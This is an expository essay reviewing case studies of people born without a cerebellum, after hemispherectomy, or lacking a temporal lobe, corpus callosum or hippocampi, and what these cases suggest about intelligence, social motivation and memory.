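Doctors have examined few living adults with the condition. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a 24-year-old woman. She is apparently also Wu and colleagues' patient, since the two papers share an author and the later one is a follow-up. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) is about RG, an Italian man whom doctors had known since he was four. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a man and a woman from Turkey.

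*Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes two Canadians who grew up before brain scans were available. *Is unilateral cerebellum sufficient?* (Deng, Tao and colleagues, 2024) describes two Chinese adults who lack only the left half of the cerebellum. The vermis, which appears several times in the table, is the narrow strip between the two halves.

| Person and age | Cerebellum remaining | Movement | Speech | Thinking and schooling | Work and family |
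|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keleher, 33 | None apparent | Slightly awkward walk; cannot ride a bicycle | Distinctive | Trouble with abstract thought; no IQ given | Office job; lives alone |
| Chinese woman, 24 | None found | Stood at 4, walked at 7, never ran | Intelligible from age 6; slurred | Mild impairment; never went to school | Married, one daughter |
| HK, 59 | Almost none | Walked at 3; unsteady, but learned to cycle | Slow and slurred | Mild to moderate deficits in IQ; writes only her name | Farm work, then a workshop for disabled people; lives alone |
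| RG, 48 | Tiny piece behind the midbrain | Walked unaided at 22 | First sentences at 6 | IQ 69 (verbal 65, performance 82) | Assembles electrical parts; lives in a supervised residence |
| Canadian woman, 55 | None found | Poor balance and falls all her life | Flat, hoarse and slurred | No test results | Accountant |
| Canadian man, 70 | None found | Markedly unsteady | Profoundly slurred | Left school after grade 5; no test results | Retired mechanic |
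| Turkish man, 61 | Small part of the vermis | Unsteady | Slurred | Severe cognitive impairment; moderate intellectual disability | No details |
| Turkish woman, 26 | Small part of the vermis | Inaccurate; poor at rapid alternating movements | Slurred | Mild cognitive impairment; mild intellectual disability | No details |
| Chinese man, 22 | Right half | Unsteady as a child, now normal | Normal | 17 out of 30 on a screening test; reads and calculates normally | No details |
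| Chinese woman, 57 | Right half and a remnant of the left | Normal | No details | Declined testing | Manual worker |

People reported to have no cerebellum may still have some cerebellar tissue. Specialists argued in 2008 and 2009 that nobody had documented a total absence in a living person, and that "near-total absence" was the better term. RG's doctors described a complete absence even though their scan showed a scrap of tissue. Any tissue that remains in these people is a tiny fraction of the normal amount.

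RG's history best shows how someone manages without a cerebellum. He stood holding on to furniture at nine, learned to read and write at about ten, and took his first steps alone at 22. By 48 he could travel by bus between towns, handle money and send text messages. He could learn almost any practical skill given enough time, and had recently learned to use a fretsaw and built a shoe rack.

RG's IQ of 69 partly reflects his slowness. In the block-pattern test, for example, he lost points mainly because he took longer to finish. But his verbal score was lower than his nonverbal score, even though verbal tests require little use of the hands. He also had real difficulty planning and switching between tasks.

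HK's doctors were cautious about blaming her low scores on the missing cerebellum. Her clumsiness may have kept her from learning things as a child and may have interfered with the tests. Her family and school may have expected little of her, and the doctors could not rule out a problem elsewhere in the brain.

### H.C. and the claim of a normal life

Byrnes writes that people without a cerebellum can live independently and hold down a job, and the cases in the table support this. Omair, Arif and colleagues went further, titling their 2018 report *Primary cerebellar agenesis in a normal man*. NORD, an American organisation for people with rare diseases, mentions reports of patients with no symptoms, but adds that other researchers dispute these reports.

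Much of the dispute concerns a Londoner known as H.C., who died in 1939 at the age of 76. People dissecting his body found by chance that he had only a small nodule in place of a cerebellum. Over the years, a story spread among anatomists that he had moved normally. In 1994 the neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein dismissed this as a medical myth. He said that there was no evidence of how H.C. had moved, and that people born without a cerebellum always had profound motor deficits.

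The records then turned up in a garage. The anatomist J. D. Boyd, who had presented the case in 1940, had kept a folder on it, and his son published the contents in 2010 in *Cerebellar agenesis revisited*. The paper reports that H.C. entered a hospital at 67 with a bone disease and dementia and stayed until he died. A neurologist there found "a simple man" with slow, slurred speech, a fair memory for his own life and limited general knowledge. He looked after himself and walked unassisted. His death certificate gave his occupation as manual labourer.

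Boyd concludes that H.C.'s working life "was not curtailed" by the missing cerebellum. A job title on a death certificate isn't enough to establish that, because it doesn't show how long he worked, how well, or with how much help. Boyd admits that the records contain nothing about H.C.'s movement in his working years or his development as a child. The records do refute Glickstein's claim that there was no evidence, and a man with profound motor deficits is very unlikely to have found work as a labourer. But they don't support the old story that he was normal, especially mentally.

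Yu and colleagues reviewed the nine living cases known to them in 2015, including their own. Only one patient had an entirely normal neurological examination, and three had normal mental development. Mild to moderate cognitive impairment is therefore usual, although language and general learning develop.

Later summaries can make outcomes look better than they were. Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues (2022), in *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, list Yu's patient among the mild cases and mention only her problems with movement and speech, although Yu and colleagues also diagnosed a mild intellectual disability. They also list Wu's 26-year-old as a separate patient, but she is the same woman.

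The sample could mislead in either direction. Many babies with the condition have other severe malformations and die within weeks, so the adults studied are the minority who fared better. But doctors rarely scan healthy people without a reason, so mild cases can go undetected. They found the Canadian accountant's condition only because she had back pain. Her case is the strongest evidence that general intelligence doesn't require a cerebellum. An MRI scan confirmed the absence, and her occupation makes a marked intellectual disability unlikely, though an IQ test would have been much better evidence.

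### Emotion and social development

Jeremy Schmahmann, the Harvard neurologist who studies Keleher, has argued for decades that the cerebellum does for thought and feeling what it does for movement. He told NPR, "It doesn't make things. It makes things better." Schmahmann and Sherman (1998) described 20 patients with damage to the cerebellum. They doubted that failures on subtle psychological tests would persuade anyone, so they also relied on neurological examinations and simple bedside tests.

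They found a pattern they called cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome. The patients had trouble with planning, flexible thinking, spatial tasks, and producing language. Their emotional responses had also changed, often becoming blunted. Constantin quotes the kind of sentence people with cerebellar damage produce: "It's a big job, but it's not easy." The sentence is grammatical, although "but" is the wrong conjunction.

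A person with blunted emotion can still care about other people. Keleher is motivated to socialize, though his social ability is limited. His family had to teach him how to behave in company and how to show emotion. His sister calls him a great listener but says his conversations don't go deep enough to support a romance or a lasting close friendship, and he agrees. Yet he told NPR that he had "always been more into people than anything else". In a second radio story, Jon Hamilton reports that Keleher chats to people any time, any place.

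Other patients also seemed to lack social motivation, at least for a time. RG rarely looked for company before he was four and preferred repetitive activities, although he accepted cuddles. Costanzo and colleagues cite two children with near-complete agenesis who had obsessive rituals and difficulty understanding social cues. The 22-year-old man in Deng and colleagues' study was mildly depressed and scored 38 on the Childhood Autism Rating Scale, which counts as severe. That scale is for children, and we can't tell from a total score whether he wanted friends.

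In 2014 the neuroscientist Samuel Wang and colleagues proposed a reason why early damage might have such effects. They argued that signals from the cerebellum help shape distant parts of the cortex during childhood, including parts important for social behaviour. If a child loses those signals during a sensitive period, these social areas may develop abnormally and the child may become autistic. An adult with the same injury should escape this effect because those areas have already developed.

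RG's scans offer some support. Most of his large cortical networks looked normal at rest, but the executive-control network, which is strongly connected to the cerebellum, was impaired. This impairment may explain his trouble with planning, but it is not evidence about social cortex.

The hypothesis also has to explain why people with no cerebellum are not the most autistic of all. The vermis may matter most. Deng and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Alessandro Tavano and others, in which malformations of the vermis often occurred with emotional and social disorders. The man with the high autism score had no lower vermis, while the 57-year-old woman, who had no apparent difficulties, had a small one with normal folds. People with near-total agenesis often have part of the vermis, which could be why many of them are sociable. But this cannot easily explain the Chinese woman who married and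 had a child, because her doctors found no vermis.

Deng and colleagues' two patients are also harder to compare than they seem. The man's mother had a severe infection during pregnancy, which could have harmed other parts of his brain. Deng and colleagues attribute the woman's better outcome partly to extra grey matter in regions such as the frontal lobe and cingulate gyrus, but comparing dozens of regions in two people would turn up some such differences by chance.

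Costanzo and colleagues followed one girl for ten years, and her case at least shows that a single visit can be misleading. When she was five, they noted her "very high relational ability". By 11 she had social problems and anxiety, and at 15 she was much worse and taking an antipsychotic. She had a good deal of cerebellar tissue, parts of her cortex were malformed, and she carried two rare variants of a gene linked to psychiatric illness, so nobody can say how much of her decline was due to the cerebellum.

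Researchers seem never to have measured social motivation directly in a person with cerebellar agenesis, for instance by testing what they would give up to help someone else. The evidence consists of interviews, rating scales and doctors' remarks. H.C.'s neurologist recorded no "emotional defect", and HK had no significant emotional symptoms. A man born in 1883, whose autopsy revealed a single fragment of cerebellum, had learned nothing in school by age 14 but was good-natured and friendly with other children.

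In middle age, RG buys a television magazine every week, partly to tell his parents and friends about programmes he knows they like, and he shops for friends before he visits them. He does this without prompting, although as a child he showed little initiative when left alone. If the desire for company or for other people's happiness originated in the cerebellum, neither RG nor Keleher should have it.

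## One hemisphere, a missing lobe, or two hemispheres without their main connection

After a hemispherectomy, only one half of the cortex still works, whereas people born without a cerebellum have both. The person has usually also lost the hippocampus, amygdala and striatum on the side operated on. Surgeons perform the operation to stop severe, drug-resistant epilepsy that arises across much of one hemisphere. Most patients are children. In some, a stroke around birth damaged the hemisphere, or the cortex formed abnormally in the womb (cortical dysplasia). Others have Rasmussen's encephalitis, an inflammation that gradually destroys one side of the brain.

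By then, the hemisphere is usually of little use to the child. *Getting the best outcomes from epilepsy surgery* notes that surgeons generally reserve the operation for people who have already lost useful movement in the opposite hand. *Functional Outcomes After Pediatric Hemispherectomy* (Moosa, Gupta and Bingaman) reports that the youngest patient to have the operation at the Cleveland Clinic, one of the largest centres for this surgery, was ten weeks old.

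### What the operation leaves

An anatomical hemispherectomy removes a hemisphere, often including the structures deep inside it. *Ipsilateral and Contralateral Auditory Brainstem Response Reorganization in Hemispherectomized Patients* describes a less extensive version that removes only the cortex and white matter. A functional hemispherectomy removes less and disconnects the rest, and a hemispherotomy relies mainly on cutting connections. In *Not surgical technique, but etiology, contralateral MRI, prior surgery*, Ramantani, Bulteau and colleagues studied 457 children with epilepsy and found that the technique did not determine whether the seizures stopped.

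Disconnected tissue stays alive because it keeps its blood supply. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* describes scans of two people whose right hemisphere had been disconnected but left in the skull. Blood flow there was about 17 units in one person and 34 in the other, compared with 45 in healthy people. Activity was still synchronized between regions within the isolated hemisphere, but not with the left hemisphere. Such tissue should contribute nothing to what the person says or does, so it can be counted as missing for most purposes.

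After either operation, the person still has one working copy of each paired structure in the hemispheres, as well as the hypothalamus, brainstem and cerebellum. In Byrnes's terms, the surgeons have removed nearly half of the forebrain part of the Learning Subsystem and almost none of the Steering Subsystem. His theory therefore predicts that patients will still want company and care about others. But a theory that places the origin of social motivation in the amygdala or the vmPFC predicts the same, because the patient still has one of each. Children who lack both hemispheres are a better test of his theory.

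### Eight adults with one hemisphere

The most detailed scans come from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) covers six adults who had the operation as children. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) covers four people, two of whom apparently also took part in the first study, since their details match. The table lists the eight people by age at surgery. The verbal and perceptual scores come from parts of the Wechsler test and use the same scale as IQ.

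| Side lost | Cause | Age at surgery | Verbal score | Perceptual score | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Cortical dysplasia | 3 months | 91 | 72 | Both |
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 4 | 109 | 95 | 2019 |
| Left | Stroke around birth | 6 | 101 | 95 | Both |
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 7 | 105 | 74 | 2019 |
| Left | Stroke around birth | 8 | 109 | 89 | 2019 |
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 11 | 118 | 86 | 2019 |
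| Right | Stroke around birth | 15 | 101 | 86 | 2021 |
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 20 | 109 | 93 | 2021 |

All eight scored higher on the verbal tests (about 105 on average) than on the perceptual ones (about 86). This was true even of the two women who had lost the left hemisphere, which handles language in most people. Language seems to take priority in whichever hemisphere remains, and this seems to reduce spatial ability somewhat. The perceptual scores may also understate how well these people reason, because one of the tests involves arranging blocks, which is harder with one weak hand and, typically, no sight in half of the visual field.

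In the 2019 study, the participants lay in a scanner with no task to do while the researchers recorded changes in blood oxygen, an indirect measure of brain activity. In healthy people, activity in certain regions reliably rises and falls together, and neuroscientists group these regions into networks for functions such as vision and attention. Kliemann and her colleagues divided the remaining hemisphere into 200 patches belonging to seven networks. They compared it with single hemispheres from six matched volunteers and from a public collection of 1,482 scans.

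The usual networks were all there, and the regions within each were about as strongly linked as in healthy people. The pattern of links was stable enough for the researchers to identify five of the six participants from a second scan, and they also identified five of the six volunteers. The links between networks were stronger than usual. Four of the six participants were above the 95th percentile of the large sample for the strength of these links, and a fifth was above the 90th. Kliemann told Caltech that the increase occurred in all six, but in the last participant it was clear only in the networks for vision and for touch and movement.

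Kliemann's explanation was that the networks seemed to be "collaborating more". But in an exploratory analysis in the paper, the people with the greatest cognitive difficulties tended to have the most connectivity between networks, and the two people with the most unusual brains had perceptual scores of 72 and 74. The extra connectivity may therefore mean that compensation has partly failed and the networks have not separated properly, though six people are too few to settle this. Fisher and colleagues found the same increase in all seven networks of the man who lost a hemisphere in middle age, so it does not require a growing brain.

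### Social tests with one hemisphere

The four people in the 2021 study had IQs of 80, 95, 96 and 105. On a standard test of perceiving and reasoning about emotions, every score was within 0.7 standard deviations of the average. They also completed questionnaires about mood, anxiety, empathy and social difficulties associated with autism. Nobody showed a consistent impairment. The woman without a left hemisphere came closest to impairment on the questionnaire about social difficulties, scoring 1.4 standard deviations from the average towards the autistic end.

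The empathy questionnaire is the measure most relevant to social motivation, because its designers meant it to measure the drive to empathise. Two of the three people without a right hemisphere rated themselves 1.6 and 2.2 standard deviations above average. The third's self-rating was 1.15 standard deviations below average, and that of the woman without a left hemisphere was slightly below average.

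These are self-ratings, and people who have had this operation may not judge themselves accurately. *Global Neurocognitive Outcomes and Daily Living Skills after Pediatric Hemispherectomy* (Paul, 2026) compares patients' ratings of their everyday skills with ratings by informants who know them. The patients rated themselves above average overall and in social skills, but the informants' ratings indicated impairment overall and in practical skills. Paul's summary does not list social skills among the areas the informants rated as impaired, which is mildly reassuring.

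The participants also watched a short Pixar film, *Partly Cloudy*, in the scanner. In healthy people, one network becomes active when they think about a character's beliefs and feelings, and another when they think about bodily states such as pain. All four participants had both networks in their one hemisphere, and activity was more closely matched within each network than between the two. This shows that their brains process the two kinds of information separately, but not whether they mind that the character is in pain.

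Kliemann and colleagues found the four people with one hemisphere indistinguishable in conversation from people with two. They made small talk and laughed at the experimenters' jokes. But all four described some trouble in everyday social life, such as having few friends or finding it hard to interpret non-verbal signals. Most likely, they want company but have some difficulty with the social skills it takes, though nobody tested what they would give up for another person.

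The results do weaken the idea, proposed by some researchers, that non-verbal social communication depends on the right hemisphere. Studies of adults with strokes suggest that this hemisphere matters more than the left for recognising and expressing emotion. But three of the four people lacked a right hemisphere, including one who had kept his until he was 20. Kliemann and her colleagues conclude that the right hemisphere cannot be essential for social and emotional processing "in any rigidly innate way". The man who kept his until 20 had his first seizures at 11, so his left hemisphere may have started to take over long before the surgery.

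### The usual outcome

Most people who have this operation do much worse. *Determinants of intellectual and developmental outcomes in a multicenter pediatric hemispherotomy cohort* (Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues, 2025) reported on 296 children and adolescents a median of two years after surgery. The study measured IQ, or a developmental quotient for children who could not take an IQ test.

| Score after surgery | Share of patients | Share of the general population |
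|---|---|---|
| Above 85 | 11% | about 84% |
| 70–84 | 16% | about 14% |
| 55–69 | 22% | about 2% |
| Below 55 | 51% | about 0.1% |

Paul's sample of 35 people, aged 9 to 41, had IQs from 42 to 98. The mean was about 71, even though she excluded people who could not speak, who had a major malformation in the remaining hemisphere, or whose development was delayed before their seizures began. She calls the analysis preliminary.

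Daily life varies just as widely. In *The spectrum of long-term cognitive and functional outcome after hemispherectomy in childhood*, van Schooneveld, Braun and colleagues followed 31 Dutch patients for at least five years. Outcomes ranged from profound intellectual disability and dependence on others for almost everything to low-normal cognition and a reasonably independent life. Parents still rated their children's quality of life at 72.5 out of 100 on average.

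Moosa and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic collected reports from the families of 125 patients and analysed 115 of the reports. More than two-thirds of the children spoke well enough for ordinary conversation, but only 18% of those old enough to read did so at the level expected for their age. About a quarter had serious behavioural problems. Two-thirds went to mainstream schools, nearly all with extra help. Five of the 24 patients who had reached adulthood had paid work.

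Such employment figures do not seem unusual after large operations. *Epilepsy and Employment in Europe* cites a long-term study of childhood epilepsy surgery in which 76% of people who had surgery on one lobe had jobs, compared with 10% of those who had surgery on several. The second group presumably also had more extensive disease. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* mentions two patients with good outcomes, who completed university and hold driving licences, but gives no IQ scores for them.

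These low averages do not show how well a healthy hemisphere can do on its own, because nearly all the patients had a serious brain disease, years of seizures and strong medication, and many were already impaired before the operation. Surgery often leaves a person's abilities about where they were. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen’s encephalitis* describes a 2024 study of 44 patients with Rasmussen's encephalitis, in which cognition stayed stable after surgery in 64%. The fair comparison would be with similar children who kept the diseased hemisphere, but surgeons cannot ethically withhold the operation from children who need it.

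### Cause, age and side

The condition of the remaining hemisphere seems to matter more than the loss of the other one. In Ramantani's cohort, children with visible abnormalities on the supposedly healthy side had roughly half the odds of being in a better outcome group. The odds were 70% lower for children whose epilepsy came from polymicrogyria, a malformation in which the cortex has too many small folds. Paul found no link between the cause and the outcome, but her study excluded many of the people whose remaining hemisphere would also have been affected by the cause.

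Children who stayed on anti-seizure drugs after surgery also did worse. Ramantani and colleagues call drug withdrawal the only factor doctors can change and urge them not to delay it. The drugs could plausibly contribute to the worse outcomes because they can slow thinking, but doctors keep children on medication largely because they still have seizures or seem likely to, so part of the association may be due to the seizures. Moosa and colleagues found that freedom from seizures was the best single predictor of walking, speech, reading and behaviour.

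Ramantani and Paul both found that the earlier the epilepsy began, the worse the outcome, even though younger brains reorganise more easily. A child who falls ill at eight has had eight years of fairly normal development, while one who has seizures from birth may never have had a healthy period in which to learn. Diseases that begin before birth are also more likely to affect both hemispheres. In the table of eight adults, the man who had surgery at three months has the lowest verbal and perceptual scores, and the one who had it at 20 is among the best.

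Paul found that people who had lost the right hemisphere had a higher mean IQ than those who had lost the left (81 versus 63) and did better in language and processing speed. A 2022 study of 40 people with Rasmussen's encephalitis likewise found better language and verbal IQ in those who kept the hemisphere dominant for language. The Cleveland group found no significant effect of which hemisphere was lost on language, but it relied on families' reports, which may not distinguish adequate language from good language.

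The way researchers define recovery can also make it look better than it was. The Rasmussen's review cites a small series in which all six patients recovered a "normal" verbal IQ, but this meant any score above 70, which about 98% of the population has. The two women in the Caltech studies are better evidence that the right hemisphere can learn language well, since they scored 101 and 109 without a left hemisphere.

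One hemisphere can therefore support average general intelligence. Nobody in Paul's sample scored above 98, and the highest full-scale IQ in the 2021 Caltech study was 105. It is unclear whether one hemisphere is not enough for a very high IQ or whether the underlying diseases limited these scores.

### EG, who has no left temporal lobe

The case of a woman known as EG suggests that high verbal ability, at least, can survive the early loss of a large part of the left hemisphere. When EG was 25, doctors scanned her brain during treatment for depression and found that most of her left temporal lobe was missing. The most likely cause is a stroke before or around birth. In February 2016, she read a newspaper article about brain research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and emailed one of the scientists about her brain.

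Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues (2022), in *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language*, tested EG at 54 and again at 57. She has a graduate degree, and she reports that her vocabulary is in the 98th percentile and that she knows Russian well enough to have dreamed in it. Doctors had told her that she should have seizures and the vocabulary of a ten-year-old. Her only complaint about language is that she is a "terrible speller".

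To find where EG's brain processes language, the researchers scanned her while she read sentences and then lists of pronounceable nonsense words. Regions that respond more strongly to the sentences belong to the language network. In most people these regions are mainly in the left temporal and frontal lobes. EG's were in the right hemisphere, and they responded about as strongly as the left-hemisphere language networks of 145 other people.

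Her left frontal lobe was intact but had no language areas, either in the first session or three years later. It did respond when she did difficult arithmetic. Tuckute and her colleagues infer that language areas in the frontal lobe develop only if the temporal lobe on the same side supplies them with input. This fits well with Byrnes's view that what a patch of cortex comes to do depends on its connections. Without its usual input, this patch learned something else. However, this is only one person, and her left frontal lobe may have lacked language areas because her right hemisphere had already taken over language.

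Tuckute and her colleagues write that EG was born without a left temporal lobe, while Li, Kean and colleagues (2023) specify the left superior temporal lobe, the upper part. Li, Kean and colleagues looked for the area on the underside of the left temporal lobe that normally specialises in written words, so at least some of the tissue there survives. Neither that area nor the matching one on the right responded selectively to words, yet EG reads normally. Her responses to faces were typical on both sides. EvLab, the MIT laboratory that studies her, lists the paper under a title that describes her word area as "spatially distributed".

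EG's sister lacks a right temporal lobe and also has no symptoms, according to Medical Xpress' *Woman with no left temporal lobe developed a language network* (2022). The two cases suggest that a person can do without one temporal lobe, left or right, if the loss is early and the other side is healthy, but they don't show that a person could lack both. The experiments on EG tested language and perception and did not measure how she feels about other people.

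### Born without a corpus callosum

In agenesis of the corpus callosum, both hemispheres are present but the main connection between them never forms, or forms only in part. *Integration Between Cerebral Hemispheres Contributes to Defense Mechanisms* (Paradiso, Brown and colleagues, 2020) cites California birth records showing a frequency of one in 4,000. Many affected children also have a genetic syndrome or other malformations, which usually determine how they develop. When the missing callosum is the only major abnormality, general intelligence is often normal, but some people have developmental delays, which can be severe.

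Most people born without a corpus callosum still have a smaller bridge between the hemispheres, the anterior commissure, which signals can cross. Many also have Probst bundles, fibres that should have crossed to the other side but turned and ran lengthwise instead. People born without a callosum do not have the full disconnection syndrome of split-brain patients, whose corpus callosum surgeons cut to treat epilepsy. For example, they can pass sensory information between the hemispheres, though less well than people with a callosum, while split-brain patients cannot do this in the usual way.

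Studies of social ability in this condition usually include only people of roughly average intelligence. Paradiso and colleagues' 27 participants had IQs from 83 to 122, with a mean of 97.5. Lábadi and Beke (2017), in *Mental State Understanding in Children with Agenesis of the Corpus Callosum*, compared 18 children with the condition, aged about six to eight and with a mean IQ of 98, with 18 others whose mean IQ was 101. In earlier work that Lábadi and Beke review, people with the condition processed information slowly and had trouble with abstract reasoning and problem solving, especially as tasks became more complex, but had little difficulty naming objects or understanding ordinary speech.

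The social problems are of the same kind. People with the condition often take idioms and proverbs literally, miss the point of jokes and don't pick up on tone of voice. When 22 of them made up stories about pictures of people, they used more words than others did, but a smaller share of their words were about emotions, thoughts or social life.

Lábadi and Beke tested whether children understood that other people can hold false beliefs. In the easier task, a child finds pencils in a sweet box and says what their mother, who has not looked inside, would expect to find. In the harder one, a doll called Sally secretly watches another doll, Anne, move a marble, and the child must say where Anne thinks Sally will look for it. The children without a corpus callosum were mildly impaired at understanding minds and recognising emotions, and their parents reported more behavioural problems.

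Results from adults are mixed. In one study, they did as well as others on written stories about beliefs and social blunders but had trouble with videos of social situations, for example in detecting sarcasm. A video presents words, faces and tone of voice at once, and the viewer cannot pause to think.

Bridgman, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Facial emotion recognition in agenesis of the corpus callosum*, showed photographs of faces for one second each to nine adults with the condition and nine without. Those with the condition named 71% of the emotions correctly, compared with 82% for the comparison group, and had particular trouble with fear and anger. They also spent less time looking at the eyes. They could tell men from women as well as the comparison group could, so they did not simply see faces poorly. The comparison group had a higher average IQ (112 against 98), but the difference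 in emotion recognition remained when the researchers compared seven people from each group whose IQs were closer.

Many of these traits also occur in autism. In a study that Bridgman and his colleagues cite, 30% of 26 adults without a callosum met the criteria for an autism diagnosis based on their current symptoms. Lábadi and Beke add that very few still met them once the researchers considered childhood history. These adults' social difficulties may therefore resemble autism but have developed differently.

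### A man whose concern for others looked normal

Difficulty in reading people is a loss of social ability. The most informative case for social motivation is a 29-year-old man known as AG, described in *Self-referential and social cognition in a case of autism* (Lombardo, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2012). The researchers had recruited him for a study of autism and learned only from his scan that he lacked almost all of his corpus callosum. He had an IQ of 85 and lived with his parents.

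AG filled in a questionnaire that separately measures several parts of empathy, including empathic concern (warmth and compassion towards people in trouble) and perspective-taking (the habit of considering other people's point of view). Thirty people without autism and 30 autistic people with an intact callosum took the same tests.

| Measure | AG | Mean without autism | Mean with autism |
|---|---|---|---|
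| Empathic concern | 18 | 18.9 | 15.8 |
| Catching others' emotions | 41 | 42.0 | 37.5 |
| Perspective-taking | 6 | 18.5 | 14.3 |
| Reading mental states from eyes | 20 | 27.0 | 23.7 |

AG reports that he cares about others roughly as much as most people do but rarely takes their perspective. Lombardo and colleagues suggest that the corpus callosum matters more for cognitive empathy than for emotional empathy.

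Their statistics make the contrast look firmer than it is. They counted AG as different from a group if he fell outside the 95% confidence interval for its mean. That interval shows how precisely they estimated the mean, and many ordinary individuals fall outside it. The intervals imply a standard deviation of about 5 points for perspective-taking. With that value, Crawford and Howell's test gives t ≈ −2.4, so only about 1% of people without autism would score as low as AG. About 7% of autistic people would score that low, which is too many to show that he is more impaired than autistic people in general.

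His normal score for concern is also open to doubt. AG scored 70 on a scale of difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, where the average was 42. A man who has trouble identifying his own feelings may misjudge how much he feels for others. Lombardo and his colleagues raise this problem and call for tests of behaviour.

### Why one hemisphere might do as well as two

Surprisingly, losing one hemisphere seems to do less social harm than losing the main connection between the two. The four Caltech participants with one hemisphere had normal scores for emotional understanding, while people with two poorly connected hemispheres often have trouble with it.

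Selection is part of the explanation. Kliemann and her colleagues accepted only people with normal intellectual functioning who could complete a long series of tests and lie still in a scanner. In Ramantani's cohort, only 27% of patients scored 70 or more. The studies of callosal agenesis also set a minimum IQ, of 75 or 80, but this excludes a smaller share of people whose only major abnormality is the missing callosum. The comparison is therefore between exceptional people with one hemisphere and more typical people without a callosum.

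Selecting participants for high IQ would raise social scores only if the two were correlated. In Bridgman's study, IQ did not predict how well people without a corpus callosum recognised emotions. However, people with severe social difficulties are less likely to volunteer for days of testing with strangers, whatever their IQ.

The two groups also took different tests. The hemispherectomy participants did not have to view faces for one second at a time or interpret sarcasm in videos, the kind of task that people without a callosum find hardest. The two groups report similar problems in everyday life. The apparent advantage of having one hemisphere might disappear if both groups took the same tests.

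If people born without a corpus callosum have more trouble recognising sarcasm than people who lost a hemisphere early, the wiring might explain the difference. Bridgman and colleagues describe a model in which the left hemisphere handles grammar and literal meaning, while the right handles tone of voice and wider associations. To recognise sarcasm, a listener must combine the two quickly. Someone without a callosum may have two specialised hemispheres with only a narrow connection between them. In someone who lost a hemisphere early, all these functions have to develop on one side, where the connections are short and intact.

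This would explain why people without a callosum do worse when information is complex and arrives fast. But resting scans show that their left and right hemispheres work together in mostly the usual networks, so the connection cannot be very poor in every respect. The missing callosum may also be a sign of broader differences in brain development, whereas a child who has a stroke on one side can have a healthy hemisphere on the other.

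Split-brain patients help separate these possibilities, because their callosum developed normally before surgeons cut it. According to Paradiso and colleagues, they too have trouble recognising and describing their own feelings. This suggests disconnection itself causes some of the difficulty, although these patients also had severe epilepsy.

To compare the two groups directly, researchers would match people with one hemisphere and people without a corpus callosum on IQ, then give both groups the same timed tests involving faces and conversation. To measure motivation, they would also have to give participants chances to give up something to help someone, and ask relatives how the participants treat people at home.

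## The hippocampus

People who lose one hemisphere keep the hippocampus on the other side. In the 1950s, a surgeon's experiments showed that people who lose much of both hippocampi reason as well as before but forget almost everything that happens to them.

The hippocampus stores single events quickly. When someone meets a friend in a café, different parts of the cortex process the face, the voice and the room. The hippocampus links these, so that the room alone can later bring back the whole meeting. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) describes the usual theory that, over time, the cortex comes to store the gist of such events by itself, a process called consolidation, while the details of each one fade.

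In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, for events a person has lived through, from semantic memory, for words, facts and concepts. Remembering a holiday in Paris is episodic, and knowing that Paris is the capital of France is semantic. Skills such as riding a bicycle belong to neither, since people show them by doing them and often can't describe them. If people first store every fact as part of the memory of an event, a child with a badly damaged hippocampus should learn very few facts.

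### H.M.

Henry Molaison, known as H.M. until his death, was an American factory worker whose epilepsy had left him unable to work. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus and most of the amygdala. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that his IQ rose from 104 shortly before the operation to 112 about 20 months after it, perhaps because he was less drowsy. It was still 112 in his early seventies, according to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*.

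But his memory was impaired. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of the psychologist Brenda Milner, he could not remember having eaten.

Scoville had performed similar operations on psychiatric patients, hoping to relieve their psychosis. Seven of the ten patients in the 1957 paper completed an IQ test and a memory test, both of which have an average score of about 100.

| Patient | Side of removal | Distance removed from the tip of the temporal lobe | IQ | Memory score |
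|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | Both | 8 cm | 112 | 67 |
| M.B. | Both | 8 cm | 78 | 60 |
| D.C. | Both | 5.5 cm | 122 | 70 |
| M.R. | Both | 5 cm | 123 | 81 |
| A.Z. | Both | 5 cm | 96 | 84 |
| I.S. | Both, sparing the hippocampus | 4 cm | 122 | 125 |
| E.G. | Right only | 9 cm | 93 | 90 |

Memory was worst in the patients who had lost the most hippocampus on both sides, but IQ did not follow this pattern. M.B.'s low IQ is hard to interpret because most of the psychiatric patients were too disturbed for detailed testing before surgery.

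H.M.'s IQ score makes his general intelligence look better preserved than it was, because he had lost much of his ability to learn. An IQ test mostly measures knowledge learned years earlier and the ability to solve problems that take a few minutes. H.M. could keep information in mind for that long if nothing distracted him.

Researchers once tried to teach H.M. eight rare words, such as "quotidian". Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020) recount in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* that healthy people needed about seven trials on average. H.M. had not learned a single word when the researchers gave up, and they estimated he would have needed 335 trials. Over the decades he did learn a little about newly famous people, though he might recognise a name as famous without knowing whether it belonged to a man or a woman.

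H.M. could still learn skills. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, and he improved over three days although he never remembered doing it before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* disputes the common interpretation that skill is independent of factual knowledge, because H.M. received spoken instructions every time and used them.

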